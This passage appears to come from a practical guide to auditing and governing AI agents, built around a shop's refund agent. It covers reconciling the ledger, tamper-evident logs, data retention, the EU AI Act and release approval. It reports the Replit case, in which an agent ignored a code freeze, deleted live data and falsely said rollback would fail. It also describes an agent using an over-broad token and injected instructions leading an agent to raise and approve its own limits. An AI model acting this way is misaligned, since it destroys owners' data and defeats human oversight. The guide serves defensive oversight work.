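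False alarms would probably cause the shop more trouble. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, someone would need to review about five of the shop's 412 monthly refunds. The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, so the rate for refunds could be quite different. The shop should measure it on its own work, because staff who often find good refunds blocked may look for ways around the gateway.

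### Reconciling the ledger with the payment service

To find missing entries, the shop compares the ledger with the payment service's list of refunds for the same month. It has to use one time zone and include every key the agent used. Otherwise, a refund near midnight or a key rotation could look like a gap. It should match records by the payment service's refund identifier, because matching by amount and time could pair the wrong records if two customers each receive £30 in the same minute.

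In this example, the payment service shows 412 refunds under the agent's credential and the ledger shows 405. The shop must match them in both directions before subtracting. If five ledger entries had no corresponding payment, the ledger would cover only 400 of the refunds and 12 would be missing. Here all 405 entries match, which leaves seven refunds unaccounted for. Action coverage is:

405 ÷ 412 = 98.3%

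Of the 405 records, 391 have all ten required fields and 14 lack two. Field completeness, which Nian and colleagues call record fidelity, is therefore:

(391 × 10 + 14 × 8) ÷ (405 × 10) = 4,022 ÷ 4,050 = 99.3%

Only 391 of the 412 refunds, or 94.9%, have a complete record, even though both percentages look reassuring. The averages also don't show which fields and refunds are affected. If all 14 incomplete records are for refunds above £100 and lack the approver and approval time, the shop may be unable to check most of its large refunds.

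The seven unmatched refunds matter most. An incomplete record still identifies a run, so the shop can look for the missing approver in the gateway's log or the trace. For an unmatched refund, the shop knows only that someone used the agent's key to issue it, not who asked for it, whether anyone approved it, or whether the agent was involved.

The missing records may not be a random sample either. Someone who steals the key and calls the payment service directly will leave no ledger entries, so even very high coverage doesn't rule out theft. The shop should also compare the amounts. If the 412 refunds total £16,480 and the seven unmatched ones total £3,300, the ledger is missing 1.7% of the refunds but 20% of the money.

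If all seven refunds were made during the four minutes when the ledger's database was restarting, and they appear in the gateway's log, the ledger probably lost the entries. If the refunds came from an unfamiliar IP address and the gateway has no record of them, the shop should revoke the key at once and investigate afterwards.

With the old shared credential, the shop could not isolate these seven refunds. If the nightly job made 610 refunds that month and the warehouse program made 290, the payment service would show 1,312 refunds under one account. Subtracting the agent's 405 ledger entries would leave 907, with the seven mixed in among 900 legitimate refunds by other programs. Even if complete logs from those programs let the shop find the seven, the credential would not show which program had made them.

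Zhao works through a similar invented case. An email gateway shows four messages from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The signature is valid, but a person may have used the same account, so an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth message. The shop's seven refunds disprove the claim that the ledger contains every use of the agent's key. The shop still needs other evidence, such as the gateway's log, to show that the agent itself made the refunds.

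The 98.3% applies only to completed refunds. Refused calls never reach the payment service, so the shop has to compare the ledger with the gateway's log to find out whether the ledger is missing any.

### When no system has a complete list

The shop can count the missing refunds because the payment service lists every refund. The shop needs another method for address changes in a database that keeps only the latest value.

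A simple way to check for gaps is to have the gateway number each change. If the ledger contains numbers 56 and 58 but not 57, an entry is missing. This check can't detect entries lost from the end of the sequence, so the gateway should regularly save its latest number somewhere else. It also can't detect actions that bypass the gateway, because they get no number. In Theodoro's simulations, when one action in 20 bypassed the gateway, estimates based on the counter almost never included the true total.

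If no counter is available, the shop can estimate the gap by capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. It compares the logs with the final state of the database. Suppose 120 changes appear in both, 80 only in the logs and 15 only in the database. The database shows 120 of the 200 logged changes, or 60%. If it also shows 60% of the changes that the logs missed, the 15 visible ones imply that the logs missed 25, of which 10 appear nowhere. The general formula is:

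missing from both = (only in the logs × only in the database) ÷ in both

Here that gives 80 × 15 ÷ 120 = 10, for an estimated total of 225 changes.

In Theodoro's live test, the method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs failed technical checks, and counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300. Without the final state of the data, the method had only the two logs, which had failed together, and the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

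Theodoro gives six conditions for using the estimate:

- No usable counter exists, since a complete count would make an estimate unnecessary.
- Exact identifiers link records of the same action.
- At least two logs list every action on each route, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
- One record is of a different kind from the logs, such as the final state of the data.
- The actions that the logs lost are as visible in that record as the other actions.
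- The interval allows for losses that come in blocks, as in an outage.

The shop has to check these conditions in the design of its systems, because their failure doesn't show up in the estimate. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. An intruder who avoids the logs and later restores the original data would create this kind of bias. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions, so the shop can't tell which addresses the agent changed.

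### Routine tests

Reconciliation finds gaps after they occur. The shop can find some of them earlier by creating events whose correct records it already knows.

| Test | What the shop does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded harmless action | Makes a very small refund on an order of its own | The ledger, gateway log and payment log each contain it, and the ledger entry has all ten fields |
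| Deliberately refused call | Requests a £150 refund without approval | The ledger contains the refusal and its reason, and the payment service makes no refund |
| Logging outage | Stops the ledger's database for five minutes | The gateway refuses refunds, and permitted lookups leave gap markers |
| Search for unexplained credential use | Lists every request under the agent's key | Each request belongs to a known run |

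The shop should send seeded refunds by every route the agent uses, including the 02:00 schedule, and keep a separate list so the accounts team can exclude them later. These tests are good at finding a route that nobody records, but they often miss occasional losses. If the ledger randomly missed 1.7% of refunds, the shop would need about 175 seeded refunds for a 95% chance that the ledger missed at least one of them.

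Asking the agent to make the refused call may not be enough, because the model might decline before the request reaches the gateway. A tester should also send the call directly to the gateway with the agent's identity, using one of the shop's own orders in case the gateway wrongly allows the call.

The shop should first test the outage in a copy of the system, including a slow database and a full disk as well as a complete stop. The tester needs an independent list of every request and its answer, because without it the test would miss the kind of loss that Shaw found.

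The credential search should cover every request, since a thief could use the key to look up customers' payments without refunding anything. The shop should look for requests with no run identifier, requests made before their run started or after it ended, unfamiliar IP addresses, and attempts to use retired keys. It can run this search daily with the reconciliation.

The shop also needs to test the reconciliation program, which it can do by deleting one entry from a copy of the ledger and running the comparison. If the program reports no gap, its earlier clean results are weak evidence that the ledger was complete.

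## Protecting and keeping the record

A complete ledger is weak evidence if somebody can change it undetected. If a developer altered the amount of a refund in the ledger, the shop could find the change by checking the payment log. It couldn't find an altered approval this way, because the payment service never had that field. The shop therefore has to protect the ledger itself. It also has to decide who can read the ledger, how long to keep it and how to remove customers' data from it.

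### Three levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank logs on three levels above an ordinary editable table. An append-only log accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. A hash-chained log also links its entries mathematically, so an altered entry no longer fits the one after it. In a signed log, someone signs entries or batches of them with a private key, and an outsider can check the signature without relying on the shop's systems. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed would reveal tampering with their records.

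The levels do different jobs, so the shop can use all three at once. Append-only storage prevents changes, but its administrator may be able to switch the restriction off. In an ordinary database, for example, an administrator can restore the permission to edit a table in seconds. Some cloud storage offers an object lock, which can stop even administrators from deleting a file before a set date. Chains and signatures make changes detectable but don't prevent them, so the shop still needs a backup from which to restore the original.

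### Changing the third of five refunds

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the contents of entry i, and ‖ joins data end to end. H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, h₀. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, uses this formula and stores the entry's number, the previous hash and the entry's own hash in each row.

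Suppose the ledger holds five refunds, and the third is a £120 refund that nobody approved. Someone with access to the database changes its approval field from "none" to "granted". The result of a check depends on how much else that person changes:

| What the person changes | What a check of the chain finds |
|---|---|
| The approval in entry 3 | The contents of entry 3 no longer produce the stored h₃ |
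| The approval and h₃ | Entry 3 looks correct, but entry 4 still contains the old h₃ |
| The approval, h₃, and the hashes in entries 4 and 5 | No fault, although the last hash now differs from the original h₅ |

The third alteration takes a computer a fraction of a second, because the formula is public and needs no secret. An auditor can detect it only with a copy of the original h₅.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, tried a similar change on PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions on a personal computer. Zhang logged five actions, then bypassed the program and edited the third directly in the database. The edited action's hash no longer matched the stored one, and the record failed verification. As in the first row of the table, Zhang left the stored hashes alone, so the test doesn't show that PunkGo would withstand a more careful intruder.

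A chain can also raise false alarms. If one program writes an amount as "120.00" and another writes it as "120.0", the hashes differ even though nobody has tampered with the record. The shop has to choose one field order and one format for numbers and text before it computes the first hash.

### What a chain doesn't detect

A chain protects false entries as well as true ones, and it can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. PunkGo can store false results because agents carry out their own actions and report the results, which the program doesn't check. Zhao proves that signatures don't help reveal missing actions, because omitting an action changes nothing in the entries that the organisation submits.

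Missing entries at the end of the chain also go unnoticed, as they did in Shaw's database crashes. If someone deletes the last two of five entries, the first three still form a valid chain.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this weakness in a system they built to record agents' actions. They edited or deleted an event at each of ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The chain exposed the change at nine positions and missed it at the last event, which has no successor. They also created forks, in which two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge. The shop could use a fork to show its auditor one history and the payment company another. The chain detected none of the ten forks because each version was valid on its own.

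Whoever controls the store can rewrite the whole record, starting from the first entry. Zhang says that PunkGo doesn't defend against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, alter the data and rebuild all the hashes.

### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

The shop can detect whether someone has rewritten the ledger or deleted its last entries if it regularly sends the latest hash to someone who doesn't control the ledger. Every evening, for example, it could send its outside accountant a signed message with the date, the number of entries and the last hash. An auditor later recomputes the chain up to that entry and compares the result with the accountant's copy. If someone has changed the approval in entry 3 and recomputed everything after it, the two hashes differ. If someone has deleted the last two entries, the ledger has fewer entries than the number in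 the message.

The accountant's copy reveals the change even without a signature. In a dispute, though, the signature prevents the shop from plausibly claiming that the accountant invented the hash. The ledger's administrator should not hold the signing key, and the accountant should keep every message. Otherwise the administrator could rewrite the log, sign the new hash and replace the old one.

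An entry has this protection only after the next message. If a message goes out at 18:00 each day, someone has almost four hours to alter the entry for the 14:07 refund undetected. More frequent messages shorten this period. The accountant should ask why when a message doesn't arrive on time, since an operator could delay it to gain time to edit the log.

Somebody also has to do the comparison. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that a log isn't tamper-evident unless somebody audits it. They also want auditors to compare hashes with each other, because a dishonest operator could send each auditor a different one. The shop could check the accountant's copies during its monthly reconciliation.

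Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite. They estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine measurements on a test network with assumed prices. The researchers don't test the blockchain against simpler methods, and they accept that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A blockchain is worth considering when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. The shop and its payment company could agree on a neutral party beforehand.

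An outside hash can't replace a backup. If the shop loses the ledger, the accountant can prove that it existed but can't recover any refund records from the 32-byte hash.

### Proving that one record belongs to the log

An auditor using an ordinary hash chain has to process every entry between a refund and a later hash to check the refund against that hash. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. The root covers every entry, so it can serve as the hash that the shop sends to its accountant.

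Suppose the log has eight entries and the shop wants to prove that the third is among them. It supplies entry 3 and three hashes:

1. The hash of entry 4. The auditor joins it to the hash of entry 3 and hashes the pair.
2. The hash that covers entries 1 and 2. The auditor now has a hash for the first four entries.
3. The hash that covers entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the accountant's copy of the root, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. A log of a million entries needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes each, so the proof takes about 640 bytes, plus the entry itself.

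The idea is older than AI agents. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces Merkle's trees to 1988 and related work on timestamps to 1991. Crosby and Wallach made the method practical for growing logs with untrusted operators. In their example of a log with 80 million events, proving that one event is present might take 800 MB with a hash chain, but took 3 KB with their prototype. They also showed how an operator can prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's without sending either log in full. Requiring this proof exposes forks, because an operator who has rewritten yesterday's entries can't produce it.

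A small proof can still be slow to produce. In PunkGo, a proof for a log of 10,000 entries contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, but took 19 milliseconds to produce because the program first loaded every hash in the log. A test with 100,000 entries was too slow to finish.

A shop that makes 412 refunds a month may want a Merkle tree for privacy, even though it doesn't need one for speed. To settle a dispute about one refund, the shop can give the payment company that entry and its proof without revealing other customers' entries.

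### What the protection costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their recorder on 10,000 synthetic events, in 30 runs on one computer. A plain log took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. The full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, so it added about 27 microseconds. They describe it as adding about 48, but that is its total time. Most of the extra space comes from more detailed fields and a different file format; hashes and batching account for only 36 of the 240 extra bytes. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the software had to prepare and sign the batch's hash.

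*AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a similar recorder, reports that the recorder handled about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. At that speed, a million entries would take about 22 seconds. Chaining entries took 93 times as long as adding them to a list in memory, but the ratio is high because adding to a list takes almost no time.

PunkGo was slower, at 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, mostly because it saved each entry to disk. The shop has to save each entry anyway if it wants to block refunds when logging fails, so the hashes add little delay. Managing the signing key and checking the hashes every month will probably take more of the shop's effort.

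### Secrets and customer data

The messages that best explain a refund may also contain things the shop should not keep. A customer might send a card number, or Dana might paste a password into a request. The shop should filter these out before it writes the message to the trace, because copies soon spread to backups and search indexes. A filter can recognise most card numbers by their format but will miss many passwords. If a working password or key reaches a log, the shop should replace that password or key at once, even if it deletes the log entry. The filter should leave a marker such as "card number removed", or an auditor may take the shortened message for the original.

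Filtering can also destroy evidence. If a customer's email contained hidden instructions, an investigator needs its exact wording. The shop could show staff the filtered version and keep an encrypted copy of the original for a shorter time.

Experts disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to capture it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the proposed tool call instead, because reasoning varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because the model provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. For the £80 refund, the tool call would show the amount, but the reasoning might show that the model had misread the list of returned goods. However, a model's stated reasoning isn't always the real cause of its action. The shop could keep the reasoning in the trace for a few weeks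 if its contract allows.

The shop can replace customers' names with pseudonyms such as "customer-7731", which let developers follow one customer through several runs without knowing who it is. Anyone who has the table linking pseudonyms to names, or the key if the shop creates the pseudonyms by encryption, can reverse them. The log entries therefore remain personal data for the shop, which holds both the table and the logs. Staff with access to both the logs and the order database can also identify a customer from an order number, so removing the name does little to hide the customer from them.

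### Who may read the logs

The appliedAI Institute advises organisations to define who can access logs and under what conditions. At the shop, the accounts team needs amounts, approvals and payment identifiers every month, but not customers' emails. Developers need traces of failed runs, normally with pseudonyms. An auditor may need Dana's original message for one disputed refund, and the support manager can approve that request. Whenever someone opens an original message, the shop should record it in a log that person can't edit.

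Encryption can narrow this access. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the log contains hashes and basic facts, while the full contents are stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each event. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. However, the software derives each event's key from a batch key, so a court that orders the shop to hand over the batch key can read the whole batch.

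### Deleting data without breaking the chain

If the shop deletes a customer's email from inside a chained entry, the entry's hash no longer matches, and an auditor can't tell the lawful deletion from tampering. This is another reason to keep emails in the trace and only their hashes in the ledger. *aiAuthZ* keeps old rows but clears their encrypted contents, marks the rows as redacted, and adds an entry that records the redaction. The chain still verifies, and an auditor can see when the contents were removed.

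The shop can also encrypt each email and later destroy the key, which makes copies in old backups unreadable too. This works only if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting one event's key isn't enough in their design, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. Their formulas derive the batch key from a master secret, so the shop would also have to prevent anyone from using that secret to recreate it. A separate random key for each customer would be simpler, since the shop could destroy it without affecting anyone else's data.

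Someone can still recover a short, predictable message from the remaining hash by guessing its wording and hashing each guess. The shop can guard against this by using a keyed hash, or by adding a long random value to each message before hashing it and deleting that value with the message.

Eventually the shop will want to delete whole entries. If it removes everything before January, it can keep the final hash from December and the accountant's signed copy of it, and check the remaining chain from there. Crosby and Wallach describe a more flexible method for Merkle trees, in which the operator deletes old events under an agreed rule and proves that it deleted nothing else.

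Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether a deletion satisfies data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining facts still point to a person. An entry with Dana's name, an order number and an exact time may well do so.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on "high-risk" systems, which many business agents are not. There are two groups, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set a different date for each:

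| Group | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, evaluating employees, deciding access to education | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain products, and safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Zhang's paper and other guides that give 2 August 2026 are out of date. A system in use before its group's date falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

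The refunds agent probably belongs to neither group. Annex III doesn't list ordinary refunds, and under the amendment, a system meant only for automation or service efficiency doesn't perform a safety function. The answer could change if the shop gave the agent another job, for example scoring Dana's performance, which would probably count as evaluating employees. The shop is British but has Irish customers, so it couldn't ignore the Act, which also covers organisations outside the EU when people use a system's output there.

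For high-risk systems, three articles matter most for logs. Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require hash chains or signatures.

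Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6), which activeMind.legal quotes, sets the same minimum for the deployer, which uses the system. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is probably both provider and deployer. A company that buys an agent should find out which logs the vendor holds, because each party has to keep only the logs under its own control.

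The duties in Articles 12 and 19 may still change for some products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the European Commission can limit these and other articles where existing product laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

A European logging standard should eventually explain how to meet Article 12. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a May draft, not yet a European Standard, with sections on storage, retention, log protection and privacy. It draws on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that neither was final.

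### Choosing how long to keep each record

The six-month rule is a minimum, but it doesn't allow a company to keep personal data indefinitely. The Act leaves the EU's main data-protection law, the GDPR, in force, and Articles 19 and 26 make an exception where data-protection law provides otherwise. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Zhang suggests that a legal duty to keep logs might override a customer's request for deletion, but leaves the legal analysis open. The shop couldn't rely on that argument for its refunds agent if the Act doesn't require the shop to keep that agent's logs.

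The shop therefore needs a reason for each period. It might choose these:

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's messages and customers' emails | 90 days | The accounts team finds errors within about a month, and customers need time to complain |
| Ledger entries | As long as the payment log | Auditors need both to trace a refund |
| Signed hashes, and the public keys that verify them | As long as the entries they cover | Without them, nobody can check the entries for a rewrite |
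| Log of who opened original messages | One year | Misuse may come to light long after the shop deletes the message |

If the agent were high-risk, 90 days could be too short, because the messages may be part of the logs that the Act covers. The shop should also pause deletion for any run under investigation until the investigation ends.

The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The shop can test both by asking someone other than the ledger's administrator to find the entry for a refund from several months ago, verify its hash and confirm that the messages have been deleted.

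## Preparing an agent for production

Every ledger entry includes the agent's version, but this only helps an auditor if "version 15" always refers to the same combination of parts. The shop therefore has to freeze every part before it promotes a version, which means moving it from development to production with approval.

### A release record for version 15

Whatever caused the £80 refund, the shop no longer wants the model to choose amounts. In version 15, the model gives the refund tool a list of returned items, and ordinary code adds up their prices. The new version also stops the agent from splitting one large refund into several small ones. The release record lists every part, including those that stay the same:

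| Part | Version 14 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `example-model-2026-09` | Unchanged |
| Instructions | `refund-prompt-22` | `refund-prompt-23`, which tells the agent to list the returned items |
| Tools | `refund.create` accepts an amount | `refund.create` accepts item numbers and calculates the amount |
| Settings | At most 20 tool calls per run | Unchanged |
| Permission policy | `refund-policy-37`, £100 per refund | `refund-policy-38`, £100 per order |
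| Other agents used | `lookup-agent-v3` | Unchanged |

The record also needs a hash of each part to reveal later edits. The lookup agent is on the list because version 15 will still refund £80 if the lookup agent wrongly reports that the customer returned the whole order. If another team replaces the lookup agent, the shop should repeat the refund tests.

It is less clear whether the returns policy belongs in the release, because the agent reads it during each run. A longer return period would change the agent's refunds without changing its version. The shop can leave the policy out if each run record identifies the edition the agent read.

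The shop tests version 15 on 50 invented refund requests and runs each four times, because the model's output varies. The agent passes 196 of the 200 runs. In the other four it asks for approval it doesn't need, but it never pays a wrong amount. The release record includes these results, the version of the test set, the names of the people who requested, reviewed and approved the release, and the version to restore if version 15 fails.

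### When the provider changes the model

Suppose the tests finish on 8 December, and a week later the provider changes the model without changing its name. The ledger still lists version 15, and the shop's files haven't changed. But the 200 test runs used the old model, so the shop has never tested the agent that is now making refunds.

Settings that developers leave blank can cause the same problem. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents, can supply a model, instructions and tools as "managed defaults". According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, agents that use these defaults receive whichever model AWS currently recommends. In November 2026 that was Claude Opus 5 in AWS's commercial regions. The default tools can search the web, read files and pass work to other agents. AWS warns that the defaults can change, and tells customers who need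 fixed behaviour to choose the model and instructions themselves and list each tool individually. If the shop relied on the defaults, its agent's model and abilities might change after the tests.

Since October, AgentCore's gateway has also been able to switch to another model when the usual one is overloaded or unreachable. The shop would choose the substitutes in advance, so it should test version 15 with each one and include the results in the release record.

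If the provider reports a new model name, the shop can find the change in the ledger's `model_reported` field. If the name stays the same, the shop has to repeat its tests regularly and compare the results to detect a change. A fall from 196 passes to 193 could easily be chance, but a fall to 180 probably means something has changed. The shop should then give the new combination its own version number and decide whether to approve it.

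### Separate credentials, data and ledgers

An agent in development needs its own credentials, so that a mistake in a test can't move real money. Many payment services have a test mode for this purpose. The agent should also have its own ledger and invented customers and orders.

LiveKit, which hosts voice agents, separates testing from production less. *Test your voice agents with non-production deployments* (Dwyer, 2026) describes test deployments that run in the same project as production and share its secrets. Dwyer's reason is that two separately maintained agents differ as soon as someone updates only one. Tests of a copy that differs from production are weak evidence about production, but the shop can run the same software in both places without sharing the payment key.

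On LiveKit, every deployment can read every secret, and the agent's code must choose the right one by checking the deployment's name. If a developer forgot this check for the payment key, a test refund could send a real customer £90. Dwyer also warns that with older versions of LiveKit's development kit, a test deployment starts up as production and takes real calls.

Real customer messages make tests more realistic, but they expose private details to developers. A preview feature of AgentCore generates test scenarios from an agent's traces. The business running the agent has to review these scenarios before using them. The shop should remove names, addresses and medical details during that review.

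Test runs should go in a separate development ledger. In the production ledger, they would cause mismatches during reconciliation, because the payment company's list of real refunds wouldn't contain them. The development ledger should have the same fields as the production one, so that the shop discovers a missing approver field before the agent handles real refunds.

### The Replit database deletion

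In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Replit is an online development platform. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data during development because the app used the same database for development and production. SaaStr's team hadn't realised this.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data.

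Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", though that may not be the real cause. Its false statement about the rollback shows why the owner should check recovery options independently.

In a 20 July post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised a planning mode that wouldn't put code at risk. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now read its documentation, and introduced a database screen that made the two databases easier to tell apart.

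In Replit's current setup, described in *Development and production databases*, the agent can change the development database but can only read production data, through a copy that Replit keeps up to date. When a user publishes an app, Replit flags changes to the database's structure that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. The user can first test the app on a migrated copy of the production database.

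Replit took much longer to fully remove the older system, in which development and production could share one database. New development databases still used that system until 4 December 2025, and Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

The current separation prevents the agent from changing live data but not from reading it. It also probably doesn't protect an outside database if a developer has saved the database's password where the agent can use it. The shop should not let its development agent read live data or use a saved password to reach an outside database.

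### Issuing a new production credential

Separate staging and production databases offer little protection if one credential works for both. Railway already let customers separate the two when PocketOS lost its database, but the agent found an account-wide token that worked in every environment.

The shop should issue new credentials when it promotes version 15 to production. A development key may have been on several laptops and in test logs, and coding assistants may have had access to it. If the shop reused it in production, every copy would work on live systems. Using one key for tests and real work would also bring back the problems of the old shared account.

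A test-mode payment key can't be copied this way, since it can't make real payments. The order database is the bigger risk, because its test and live copies may have the same password.

Ideally, no developer sees the production key. Once the manager approves the release, an administrator or the release software can create `paykey-refunds-v15` and store it directly in the gateway. Railway offers a similar separation, according to Abdelwahab. An administrator can restrict an environment so that other team members can deploy software to it but can't read its variables, where developers often store keys. Version 14 should keep its own key as long as the shop might need to return to that version.

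### Who may approve a promotion

The developer who built version 15 requests its promotion. Another developer reviews the instructions, code and test results, and someone from the accounts team checks the permission policy. The support manager, who owns the agent, approves or rejects the request. A very small company may have to combine some of these roles, but the requester and the approver should still be different people.

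The manager's approval should apply to the hash of the whole release record. If the developer then corrects even one word of the instructions, the hash changes and the shop needs a new approval. Without this rule, the shop could deploy a different version from the one the manager approved.

An agent can prepare a release and request its promotion, but it should not be able to approve the promotion. Suppose hidden instructions in a file lead a coding agent to raise the refund limit to £1,000. The same instructions could lead it to approve the change, so its approval wouldn't be an independent check. A different model may catch the error, but the shop should treat that model's review as another test and leave the approval to a person.

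The refunds agent should not be able to widen its own scope either, so its credentials should not allow it to change policies, assign itself permissions or choose which version of it runs in production. If it could edit `refund-policy-38`, it could raise or remove its own £100 limit.

The shop also has to block indirect routes to production. In Dwyer's example, merging code into a branch called "release" automatically deploys it to production, so an agent that can merge into that branch can promote itself. Dwyer suggests requiring reviewers to approve the production step on GitHub, the service that stores the code.

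Philogene (2026), in *Which Platforms Let AI Agents Deploy to Production Without Cloud Credentials?*, recommends limiting an agent's token to preview and staging environments and requiring a person or a policy check to approve promotion to production. Philogene runs Qovery, which sells deployment software. Qovery's interface includes a command that agents can use to promote software, so a customer needs to check that the agent's token doesn't allow it to run that command on production. For an agent that pays out money, a person should approve the release even if it passes an automated policy check.

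### Versions and identities on two platforms

On Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and hosting agents, an agent's creation date determines whether publishing gives it a separate identity. Under the earlier publishing process, which Microsoft now labels "legacy", all unpublished agents in a project shared one identity. Publishing gave an agent a new identity without the shared identity's permissions, so tool calls that had worked in development failed until somebody assigned new ones. This was inconvenient, but it gave the organisation a reason to review what the agent could access.

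Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* describes the current process. A new agent gets its own identity when it is created and keeps it when published. "Publishing" now means making the agent available in Teams and Microsoft 365. Agents created under the earlier process still share their project's identity. To migrate one, developers have to create a new agent with the same definition and reassign its permissions.

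SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a user that Foundry used the shared identity for some calls and the agent's own identity for others. An auditor should therefore have the agent make a harmless call and check which identity appears in the target system's log.

Under the new process, all versions of an agent share its identity. If the shop tested version 15 as a new version of its production agent, the test would run with production permissions. The shop should create a separate development agent for testing, preferably in another project.

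Microsoft Foundry saves every edit as a new version that nobody can alter afterwards. It sends requests to the newest version by default, so saving an edit also puts it into production. The shop can prevent this by pinning the production agent to an approved version. According to the technical blog Journey of the Geek (2026), an administrator must approve an agent before everyone in an organisation can use it in Teams. After that approval, later edits still reach those users automatically unless the shop pins a version.

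AgentCore handles versions similarly. It directs requests through endpoints, addresses that each point to one version. In an example from AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*, an endpoint named PROD points to version 2. When a developer changes a tool, AgentCore creates version 3. The DEFAULT endpoint moves to version 3 immediately, while PROD stays on version 2 until somebody updates it. If the shop uses PROD for real refunds, it can let developers create versions but allow only the release system to update that endpoint.

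In AWS's example, AgentCore runs agents from a list of settings, and each version includes the model, instructions and tools. When customers supply their own software instead, AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* describes each version as containing the software image, protocol and network settings. If that software loads its instructions from a database, someone can change the instructions without creating a new version.

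| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a version | Any edit to the agent | Any update to its configuration |
| What runs by default | The newest version | The newest version, through DEFAULT |
| How to keep production fixed | Pin a version | Use a named endpoint |
| What has its own identity | Each newly created agent | Each runtime, which can have several versions |

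AWS gives each runtime a single identity, so the shop should use separate runtimes for development and production. If they were only separate endpoints on one runtime, an auditor might not be able to tell them apart by identity in another system's log.

On both platforms, an agent's permissions can change without a new version. Version 15 in the shop's release record therefore covers more than a version on either platform, and the shop has to record the permission policy separately.

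Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about two features that a release plan might depend on. The migration guide lists splitting traffic between versions and disabling an agent as new features, but according to the configuration page, only one version can be active and the "disabled" status is not yet supported. The shop should test both features before relying on them.

### The production checklist

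Before approving version 15, the support manager should ask for evidence of six things:

| Item | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | All 200 results, the hash of the release they apply to, and pass criteria that the shop set beforehand | A successful demonstration |
| Permissions reviewed | The actual permissions exported from each target system, a reason for each one, and test calls showing that forbidden actions fail | The developer's description of the scope |
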